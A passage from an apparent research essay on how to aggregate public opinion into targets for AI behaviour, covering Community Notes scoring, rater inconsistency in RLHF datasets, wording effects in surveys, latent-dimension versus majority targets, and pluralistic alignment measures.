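Like an attitude scale, the viewpoint dimension has no natural zero, so the intercepts depend on where zero is placed. In the example, subtracting 0.25 from every rater's position and adding 0.10 to note A's intercept leaves the note's predicted ratings unchanged but raises its intercept to 0.40. The software chooses among such equivalent solutions by penalizing large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors.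 When viewpoint and general helpfulness could both explain a pattern of ratings, the model therefore tends to attribute it to viewpoint.

The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), it has the same effect as starting each note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness, so a note whose intercept would settle at 0.50 needs about 36 ratings to reach 0.40. About a third of the nearly 530,000 notes that passed the other main checks but failed this one would have passed with more ratings of the same quality.

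A single dimension can also miss some disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second dimension, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings and little left-right division, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second dimension and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, since their intercepts were low in both versions of the model. But the one-dimensional version scores them only as weakly divisive and not very helpful, so it doesn't show that one group of raters approved of them.

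### Whether raters' answers are preferences

All these methods assume that people's answers express preferences. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on Converse's work on unstable survey answers to argue that the answers often do not. They looked for cases where one person had judged the same or nearly the same content more than once.

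The first dataset was PRISM, in which people from 75 countries scored chatbots' answers out of 100. In 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. An appendix that counts far more pairs at the same level of similarity puts the figure at 55%, so it is unclear how common such differences are. In 44 pairs, the prompt, answer and chatbot were all identical. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

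Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. They classified another 14 as preferences people had constructed on the spot, for example about a neutral answer that could seem either balanced or evasive. These labels rest on the researchers' reading of each case. Some of the changes may also have been reasonable. PRISM participants first scored several chatbots' answers side by side, so a plain greeting might deserve a low score next to a warmer one and a high score next to a rude one.

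In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of two equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language.

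The three pairs show both kinds of sensitivity to wording that appear in opinion polls:

| Subject of the pair | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' education | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

The average ratings for the security prompts barely differ, although more than a fifth of people rated them very differently. Those individual differences mostly cancel out over many raters. The average ratings for the reactor prompts differ by 15 points, and adding more raters would not change that. The gap could be a wording effect, but a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, so raters may have seen a real difference between the requests.

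### What filtering removes

A developer could leave out inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. In their simulations, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". In an appendix, they report that the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half.

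The more consistent half also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness and is not just noise. But pure guessing could also look permissive, because random ratings between 0 and 100 average about 50, which is lower than the ratings others give to prompts that most people consider very harmful.

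A bigger problem is that the filter measures consistency across different prompts on the same theme, not across repeated or equivalent prompts. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured the variance of each person's ratings within a theme. They divided this by the variance expected from the same number of that person's ratings picked at random. A low ratio counts as consistent.

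Suppose two people rate five prompts about self-harm, and for each of them, five ratings picked at random would have an expected variance of 900. One person considers the whole subject dangerous and gives 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95. The other distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for methods, and gives 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95. The ratio of actual to expected variance is about 0.01 for the first person and 1.3 for the second, so the filter would keep the first and probably drop the second. Yet the second person may have thought harder about each prompt, and might give the same ratings a month later.

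The paper's own test of wording treats such distinctions as sensible, since it assumes people will rate a question about self-injury as less harmful if the user wants to understand the risks in order to avoid them. Someone who rates this way has a wider spread of ratings within the theme and so counts as less consistent under the filter. Dropping such people would also raise the average harm rating if, like the second person in the example, they are more lenient towards the milder prompts. The 18.6% therefore shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are closer to what people really think.

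Some evidence suggests that the filter does not disproportionately exclude any particular social group. Age, education, income and political views explained almost none of the differences in consistency, although a small effect would be hard to detect in that analysis of 97 people. A filter can still exclude a way of judging even if it excludes no demographic group. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

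Repeating some prompts would be a fairer test. The paper suggests giving each rater 5 to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between, which would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. This would catch raters who click at random without failing those who draw fine distinctions. It would not detect raters who consistently take "helpful" to mean different things, which requires tests of measurement invariance. It also wouldn't settle how to treat people who are truly torn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth training on. Averaging that person's repeated answers would record the preference's direction and strength, whereas excluding the person for changing answers would discard it.

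## Latent dimensions or single-question majorities as the target

Suppose a landlord asks an AI assistant for a letter raising an elderly tenant's rent by as much as the law allows. The assistant can write only the letter, or it can add that the increase may force the tenant to move out. A developer who wants the public to decide whether an assistant should volunteer moral objections like this one could use any of three value targets: the majority answer to a single question, the median position on a latent dimension (the point with half the population on each side), or the average support for the behaviour across many wordings of the question.

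The closest survey evidence comes from *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026). In one of its studies, about half of the 302 participants considered an AI that checks moral compliance, and the rest considered one that makes moral decisions. The average preference for AI was 46.9 in the compliance role and 34.5 in the decision-making role. An assistant's objection to the landlord's letter could fit either role, since it might remind the landlord of a standard that most people accept or give the assistant's own verdict on a hard case. A question that suggests one of these readings will probably draw more support than one that suggests the other.

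### One behaviour, three targets

In a hypothetical example, the developer writes five statements about the behaviour and puts each to a different random sample of 1,000 people.

| Statement | Share who agree |
|---|---|
| An AI assistant should speak up when a request could hurt someone else. | 62% |
| An AI assistant should mention moral concerns about a request. | 55% |
| An AI assistant should raise moral objections to legal requests. | 48% |
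| An AI assistant should comment on the morality of what users ask for. | 44% |
| An AI assistant should point out moral problems the user has not asked about. | 51% |

If a developer follows the majority on one question, the assistant will object when that question is the first, second or fifth, and keep quiet when it is the third or fourth.

To use a latent median, the developer would ask people about many situations in which an assistant might apply moral judgement, such as requests for a misleading advert or a harsh reference. A factor or item response model would then place each person on a dimension running from deference to the user to moral independence. To work out what a median position of 0 implies for the letter, the developer has to link that position to the behaviour through an item that describes it, and any statement in the table could serve. If opinions are spread evenly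 around the middle, a person at the median is more likely than not to agree with three of the statements and to disagree with the other two. The wording that decided the single-question majority therefore also decides what the latent median implies for the assistant's behaviour, but at a later step where fewer people will notice it.

Examples make a better link than statements because people judge something an assistant could write. The developer could show people several replies to the landlord, from a plain letter to a refusal, and ask which they prefer, though people might still react to a reply's tone or length.

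Averaged support doesn't need a latent dimension. The developer asks about this one behaviour in many wordings and estimates the average share in favour.

### A model with a term for each source of variation

One model can hold everything that the three targets use:

logit P = α_j + δ_jw + λ_jθ_i + ν_ij

Here P is the probability that person i supports behaviour j when a question describes it in wording w. The logit of P is the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P), which is 0 when P is 50% and increases with P.

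| Term | Meaning | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| α_j | General level of support for the behaviour | A representative sample, asked about the behaviour in several wordings |
| δ_jw | Shift in support caused by one wording | Random assignment of people to wordings |
| λ_jθ_i | Effect of the person's latent position, θ_i, weighted by the behaviour's loading, λ_j | The same people's answers about many behaviours |
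| ν_ij | The person's issue-specific view of this behaviour | The same people's answers about this behaviour at two or more interviews, in different wordings |

With a single wording, a survey can estimate only the sum of α_j and the wording shift δ_jw. A result of 62% could reflect a popular behaviour or a flattering description of it, and a larger sample would not show which. The wording shifts must also average zero across some defined set of wordings. Otherwise, adding 1 to every δ_jw and subtracting 1 from α_j would leave every prediction unchanged.

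The data needed to estimate ν_ij are the most expensive to collect. Lauderdale and colleagues found that the first of their two interviews was enough to estimate the share of variance due to ideology, but not to separate issue-specific views from instability. *Group Differences in Opinion Instability and Measurement Errors* (2023) notes that studies of unstable opinion usually deal with one source of error at a time, although the two most common sources are variation between items and variation between occasions. A survey would need to vary both items and occasions to fit this model. It might ask each person about 12 behaviours in one randomly chosen wording each, then ask about the same behaviours in different wordings two months later. If every behaviour had five wordings, the survey would contain 60 questions, but each person would answer only 24.

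The equation has no error term because P is a probability, which already allows for chance in the answer. The equation assumes that a wording shifts everyone by the same amount on the logit scale. If the word "morality" puts off only people who dislike religion, the model needs another term for each person's reaction to each wording.

Lauderdale and colleagues attributed 14% of the variation in responses on American political issues to ideology, 42% to issue-specific views and 45% to instability. If opinions about AI behaviour were similar, λ_j would be about 1 and the standard deviation of ν_ij about 1.75. For someone with an even chance of supporting moral objections, an increase of one standard deviation on the latent dimension would raise that chance to 73%, while an increase of one standard deviation in the issue-specific view ν_ij would raise it to 85%.

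These differences between people matter less for the population as a whole. Average support for a behaviour is P averaged over everyone and over all the wordings, and a developer can estimate it from random samples that each see one wording, without knowing anybody's θ_i or ν_ij. The two personal terms are needed when an assistant adapts to its user, or when someone wants to know how much opinion a latent target would leave out.

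### Five wordings without a majority

The five shares in the example average 52%. If a developer treated the 5,000 answers as one large poll, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from 50.6% to 53.4%. The developer could then report a small but statistically significant majority for moral objections.

That interval estimates only how the whole population would respond to these five statements. The developer wants to know about the behaviour, which could have been described in other words. For that purpose, the five statements are a sample of possible wordings, and the uncertainty depends mainly on how much they differ from one another.

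The shares lie 10, 3, −4, −8 and −1 points from their mean. The squares of these gaps add up to 190, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of wordings) gives a variance of 47.5 and a standard deviation of 6.9 points. The standard error of the mean is 6.9 / √5, or 3.1 points. With only five wordings, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors, or 8.6 points, each side of the mean. It runs from about 43% to 61%, so the survey does not establish a majority either way.

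Interviewing more people would hardly narrow the interval, because sampling error accounts for only about 2.5 of the 47.5 units of variance and the rest comes from the wordings. With the same mean and spread, the developer would need nearly 50 wordings to raise the lower limit to 50%. A sixth wording could plausibly draw anything from 31% to 73% support, so a rival pollster could report a large majority for or against.

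The data still slightly favour moral objections. If every average was equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 72% chance that average support across all wordings is above half. That may be enough for a choice that is easy to reverse, but it does not justify a company in saying that the public has asked for the behaviour.

Political scientists have developed a similar method for experiments. In *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2023) argue that researchers who want a general conclusion should define a population of topics and draw many at random, instead of choosing one. They used this method to study the effect of telling people where the parties stand on a policy, and found that its size varied considerably from policy to policy. In *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs*, Clifford and Rainey describe a way to estimate the typical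 effect with few assumptions, and a hierarchical model that also estimates the effect for each topic. With wordings in place of topics, the hierarchical model is much like the first two terms of the equation above.

Wordings are harder to sample than policies, because nobody has a list of all the ways to describe a behaviour. The developer in the example wrote all five statements, so the interval of 43% to 61% applies to the wordings this developer would tend to write. If the developer's style favours moral objections, the true average could lie well outside that interval. Letting supporters and opponents of the behaviour each write half the pool would be fairer, but the average would then depend on the decision to give them equal shares.

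### Deciding that two wordings mean the same

The calculation also depends on all five statements describing the same behaviour. The statement with 62% support mentions harm to someone else, and the others do not. A reviewer could reasonably call it a different proposal and remove it, which would lower the mean to 49.5%. Another reviewer could keep it and remove the statement with 44% support, because commenting on "the morality of what users ask for" might include praise. That would raise the mean to 54%. A reviewer's decision about which statements describe the same behaviour can therefore move the average across 50% without any change in wording.

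Sometimes it is clear whether the target should be a latent dimension or the majority on a single question. *DeliberationBench* (2026) includes one proposal that chatbots should draw on the views of a user's national organizations "regardless of their human rights records" and another that they should do so unless those views conflict with fundamental human rights. The proposals are worded almost identically but require opposite conduct in the cases that people argue about.

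The survey behind *LKValues* (2026), a project to align language models with Sri Lankan values, asked people directly how important "political freedom" was, and many rated it as not very important. People endorsed the idea more strongly when a question described a situation. The researchers concluded that the term was unfamiliar and relied more on scenarios for abstract values. That explanation may be right, but people can also approve of freedom in one sympathetic story and give it a low priority overall, in which case the direct question measured priorities better. The two results alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct, and the choice between them affects how much weight a model trained on the survey would give to political freedom.

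Some systems use labels to decide which survey items share a meaning. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) describes a method for forecasting changes in public values that replaces the wording of each World Values Survey item with a value label. For example, the statement that men make better political leaders than women is labeled "Stereotypes". That part of the system then treats two items with the same label as equivalent, whether or not respondents understood them that way.

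People can also use the same words to express different views. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 people's written instructions for an ideal AI model, from the PRISM dataset. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Even trained readers found the answers hard to classify. When two people independently coded which values a sample of the answers mentioned, their agreement was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

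Statistics can sometimes show that two wordings don't measure the same attitude. If they do measure the same attitude, people's answers to them should correlate about as strongly as random error allows and relate to other opinions in the same way. Passing this test doesn't prove that the questions are equivalent, however. People who would accept a brief moral comment might all be somewhat less willing to accept a refusal, so answers to the two questions could correlate almost perfectly even though the questions describe different behaviour.

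The developer of an AI system can test more directly whether two statements require the same conduct. It could give a panel of readers a few hundred conversations and ask which ones comply with each statement. If the readers pick the same conversations for both, the statements require the same conduct and any gap in support is a wording effect. If they pick different ones, the statements are separate proposals and the developer should report them separately. The panel should include people who disagree about moral objections, and the developer should publish the panel's decisions, because readers' opinions may affect what they count as the same.

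### What a latent target gains

Supporters of latent targets argue that they are more stable than answers to single questions. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *VALUEFLOW* that preferences can be shallow and tied to their context, while values express lasting priorities. The panel studies support this argument for individuals, since a person's average over many items is much steadier than one answer. But the distribution of answers across a whole population is usually steady already, as it was for the 1980 question about Russia. Stability is therefore a good reason to use several items in an assistant that adapts to each user, but a weak reason to base one default for everybody on a latent dimension.

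A latent target also seems hard to manipulate through the choice of phrasing, since no single item has much influence on a 20-item scale. The developer loses that protection by using one item to translate the median into behaviour. Averaging support across many wordings keeps it, because the result is already a level of support for the behaviour and needs no translation. Resistance to phrasing is therefore a reason to use many wordings, with or without a latent dimension.

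Latent models have a clearer advantage in generalizing to new situations. Users bring an assistant far more situations than any survey can cover, and a list of majority opinions gives no guidance on the ones the survey left out. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) show how well a few underlying qualities can predict opinion. They asked 589 Americans about 100 uses and treatments of AI, from thanking an assistant to letting AI decide on nuclear launches. Each person saw 12 of them, said whether each was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, and then rated how acceptable it was.

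The researchers fitted a regression to 99 of the applications, predicted the average acceptability of the one left out, and repeated this for all 100. The five qualities explained 91.4% of the variance in average acceptability, compared with 69.6% for risk and benefit alone. Some of this predictive power may come from people keeping their answers consistent, because those who disliked an application had ticked its faults shortly before rating it. Eriksson and colleagues therefore recalculated the qualities by averaging the views of people who found an application acceptable with those of people who did not. The explained variance fell to 46.6%, which is still useful for five yes-or-no judgements.

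These results support a different kind of latent model from the one used to estimate a latent median. Its dimensions, risk and dishonesty, describe applications rather than people, and they predict α_j, the general level of support for each behaviour. A person's position θ_i can predict whether they will favour moral objections more than someone else does, but not whether most people want objections in a new kind of case. A developer who needs a default for cases the survey didn't cover should therefore study what popular behaviours have in common, and would still need some people to judge the qualities of each new behaviour. Individual opinion is also much harder to predict than the average, since differences between applications accounted for only 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings.

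### What a latent target loses

The main objection is that a latent median discards issue-specific views. Someone may want an assistant to be deferential in general and still want it to mention the elderly tenant. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, a book based on British panel surveys, finds that such opinions are widespread and significantly affect people's political choices, so they are not just noise. A defender of latent targets can reply that the model may keep ν_ij alongside θ_i, which is a good reply for a personal assistant with enough data about its user. For a shared default, the remedy is to estimate α_j directly for every important behaviour and use latent structure only where there are no direct answers.

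Separate issues can still be analysed together. *Multivariate MRP* (2025) estimates how opinions on several issues combine within a population, building on a method that adjusts poll results to the population's known make-up. The estimates can show, for example, how many people want objections to the rent letter but not to a misleading advert, which a single score would not show.

A more technical objection is that the zero point of a latent scale is arbitrary. Having people choose among concrete replies to the landlord answers this well, because the replies provide the fixed points that the scale lacks. But this method measures the behaviour itself, which makes the general dimension less necessary.

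Critics also object that whoever picks the items decides what the dimension is. If most of the items concern politeness, the main dimension will probably reflect politeness, and developers will learn little from the median about harm to tenants. The public's median also depends on the type of item a developer uses. Sabin-Miller and colleagues found that conservative Americans looked more liberal when the researchers averaged their views on specific policies than when respondents placed themselves on a general scale. The best reply is that a single question puts the same power into the wording of one sentence. Outsiders can at least inspect a large pool of items if the developer publishes it along with the rules for choosing from it.

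Current practice falls well short of that. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. An outsider cannot easily judge whether a set of items covers people's values if the researchers haven't defined the term.

The opacity of latent scores is a more serious problem. Most people can understand and dispute a claim that 62% of the public agreed with a statement, but very few could check a set of loadings. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for its archives because the company claimed that its training method made them value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated that claim. A developer can explain latent scores in plain language, but support averaged across wordings is easier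 to explain, because it can be reported clearly and honestly as "between 44% and 62%, depending on the wording".

It is also harder to check whether an assistant meets a latent target. Anyone can see whether the assistant raised an objection, but judging how much "benevolence" its reply expressed requires another measurement, which developers often leave to a second language model. Kim and colleagues asked several models to score how strongly texts supported or opposed a value, from −10 to 10. For 48% of the texts, the models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed it. Having the models rank texts against each other reduced this to 29%, which still leaves considerable doubt about whether a system has reached a latent target.

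### A median or a distribution

All three targets produce a single answer for the whole public. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), training on average preferences smooths over legitimate differences between people, though it may sound democratic. Work on pluralistic alignment tries to preserve those differences.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works in or near this field and distinguishes three aims. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of views people hold on a question. A steerable model follows a perspective that someone specifies. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in some population give it.

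Matching the distribution of opinion is a poor rule for the landlord's letter. If 52% of people want the assistant to object and 48% do not, always objecting satisfies 52% of them. Objecting at random in 52% of conversations satisfies 0.52 × 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.48, or about 50%, and treats identical requests differently. With an 80 to 20 split, always objecting would satisfy 80%, and objecting at random in 80% of conversations would satisfy 68%. The distribution is the right target when the assistant describes opinion, for instance if the landlord asks what people think of such increases. Wu and Bodhwani similarly distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it.

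For a choice of action, a median can be better than a yes-or-no majority if it refers to the behaviour itself. Suppose people choose the reply they would most like the assistant to give:

| Reply to the landlord | First choice of |
|---|---|
| Write the letter without comment | 34% |
| Write it and add one sentence about the tenant | 30% |
| Ask the landlord to reconsider before writing it | 16% |
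| Decline to write it | 20% |

The median person wants the letter with one added sentence. If people prefer replies closer to their first choice in this order, that reply would beat silence by 66% to 34% and would win at least 64% against either of the stronger replies. On a yes-or-no question, 66% would favour raising moral objections, which a developer might take as support for refusing, although only 20% want a refusal.

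The median on a general dimension of moral independence has no such guarantee, because a person in the middle of that dimension may not be in the middle on rent letters. The guarantee also fails if people's preferences don't follow the order of the replies, as when someone wants either silence or a refusal and dislikes the replies in between.

Many disagreements don't need a single answer, because users can choose for themselves. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often separated what an AI model should do by default from what it should do on request, a distinction that cannot be recorded by asking people to compare two replies. A landlord using a model to write a letter to a tenant could switch off moral comments if he dislikes them. But the letter also matters to the tenant, who can't change the settings, so the public may still want to limit what users can switch off.

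### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures for a model that presents a range of views:

coverage = views that people support and the model presents / all the views that people support

validity = views that people support and the model presents / all the views the model presents

Suppose the public holds four distinct views about moral objections. A model lists two of them and a third view that nobody holds, so its coverage is 2/4 and its validity is 2/3. Listing more views could raise coverage, but inventing them would lower validity. Both measures depend on how a judge decides which sentences express the same view. A judge who counted two paraphrases of one supported view as separate views could make the model seem to present more of public opinion than it does.

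Wu and Bodhwani also treat validity as a matter of measurement. Benchmark designers choose what to measure, whose opinions count, which answers represent those opinions, and how to compare them with the model's behaviour. A weakness in any of these choices can invalidate a precise score. The main weakness of a single-question majority is that answers to one wording may represent the public badly. A latent median draws on answers to many questions, but it is less clear what it measures. Before treating a latent component as a real group or value, Wu and Bodhwani would check that it reappears in new samples of the data, predicts answers to new questions, and adds something beyond simple descriptions of people or a few of their earlier answers. They also want people to confirm any name researchers give it.

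The human percentages also need error margins. Wu and Bodhwani list question wording as a source of uncertainty in these percentages, along with sample size, answer order and the time of the survey. In the five-wording example, two models' predictions of 47% and 57% support would both fall within the interval, so the data would not show which was closer to public opinion.

Matching each question separately can also miss how opinions are related. According to *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), earlier comparisons of language models with survey data ignored the correlations between questions. Suppose half the public wants objections to rent letters, and the same half wants objections to misleading adverts. A simulated public that matched both percentages but treated the answers as unrelated would have only 25% wanting both, instead of 50%. Latent dimensions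 help because they describe which answers go together.

### Whether anyone has compared the targets

No published study appears to have compared a latent target with single-question majorities by training or evaluating models on both. Wu and Bodhwani, who reviewed work available up to October 14, 2026, still list comparing different ways to represent preferences, including observed judgements and latent factors, as a research priority.

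Perhaps the closest work is by Kim and colleagues, who used profiles of people's values to steer models, then tested how well the models predicted answers to opinion polls. With one model, Phi-4, this raised accuracy from 44.5% to 57.4% when the profiles described religious groups. The result suggests that value profiles help predict answers to single questions, but it does not show whether people would prefer an assistant built on these profiles to one built on single-question majorities.

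Other studies use latent dimensions only to evaluate models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared people with 21 language models on two dimensions derived from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression values. People's preferences varied widely, while all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. The researchers chose such broad dimensions to establish "a strong negative result". This use is sound because a model that fails to reflect the largest differences between people will not reflect the smaller ones. However, a model that passed might still be wrong about most particular issues.

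Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, placed 106 models and about 95,000 survey respondents in a space of ten values. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. About 92% of the gap came from a difference in average position and the rest from a difference in spread. On this evidence, shifting a model's average position would do more to close the gap than widening the range of its answers. The spread is hard to interpret because a model's spread comes from asking one system repeatedly, while a country's comes from differences between people.

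A direct test would be fairly simple to design. A developer could train three versions of one model, one on single-question majorities, one on a latent median and one on averaged support. A new sample of people would then judge the versions' replies to requests that none of the surveys had covered. The judges would need to compare whole replies to cases like the landlord's letter, because scoring on survey questions or latent dimensions would favour whichever version had trained on that kind of measure.
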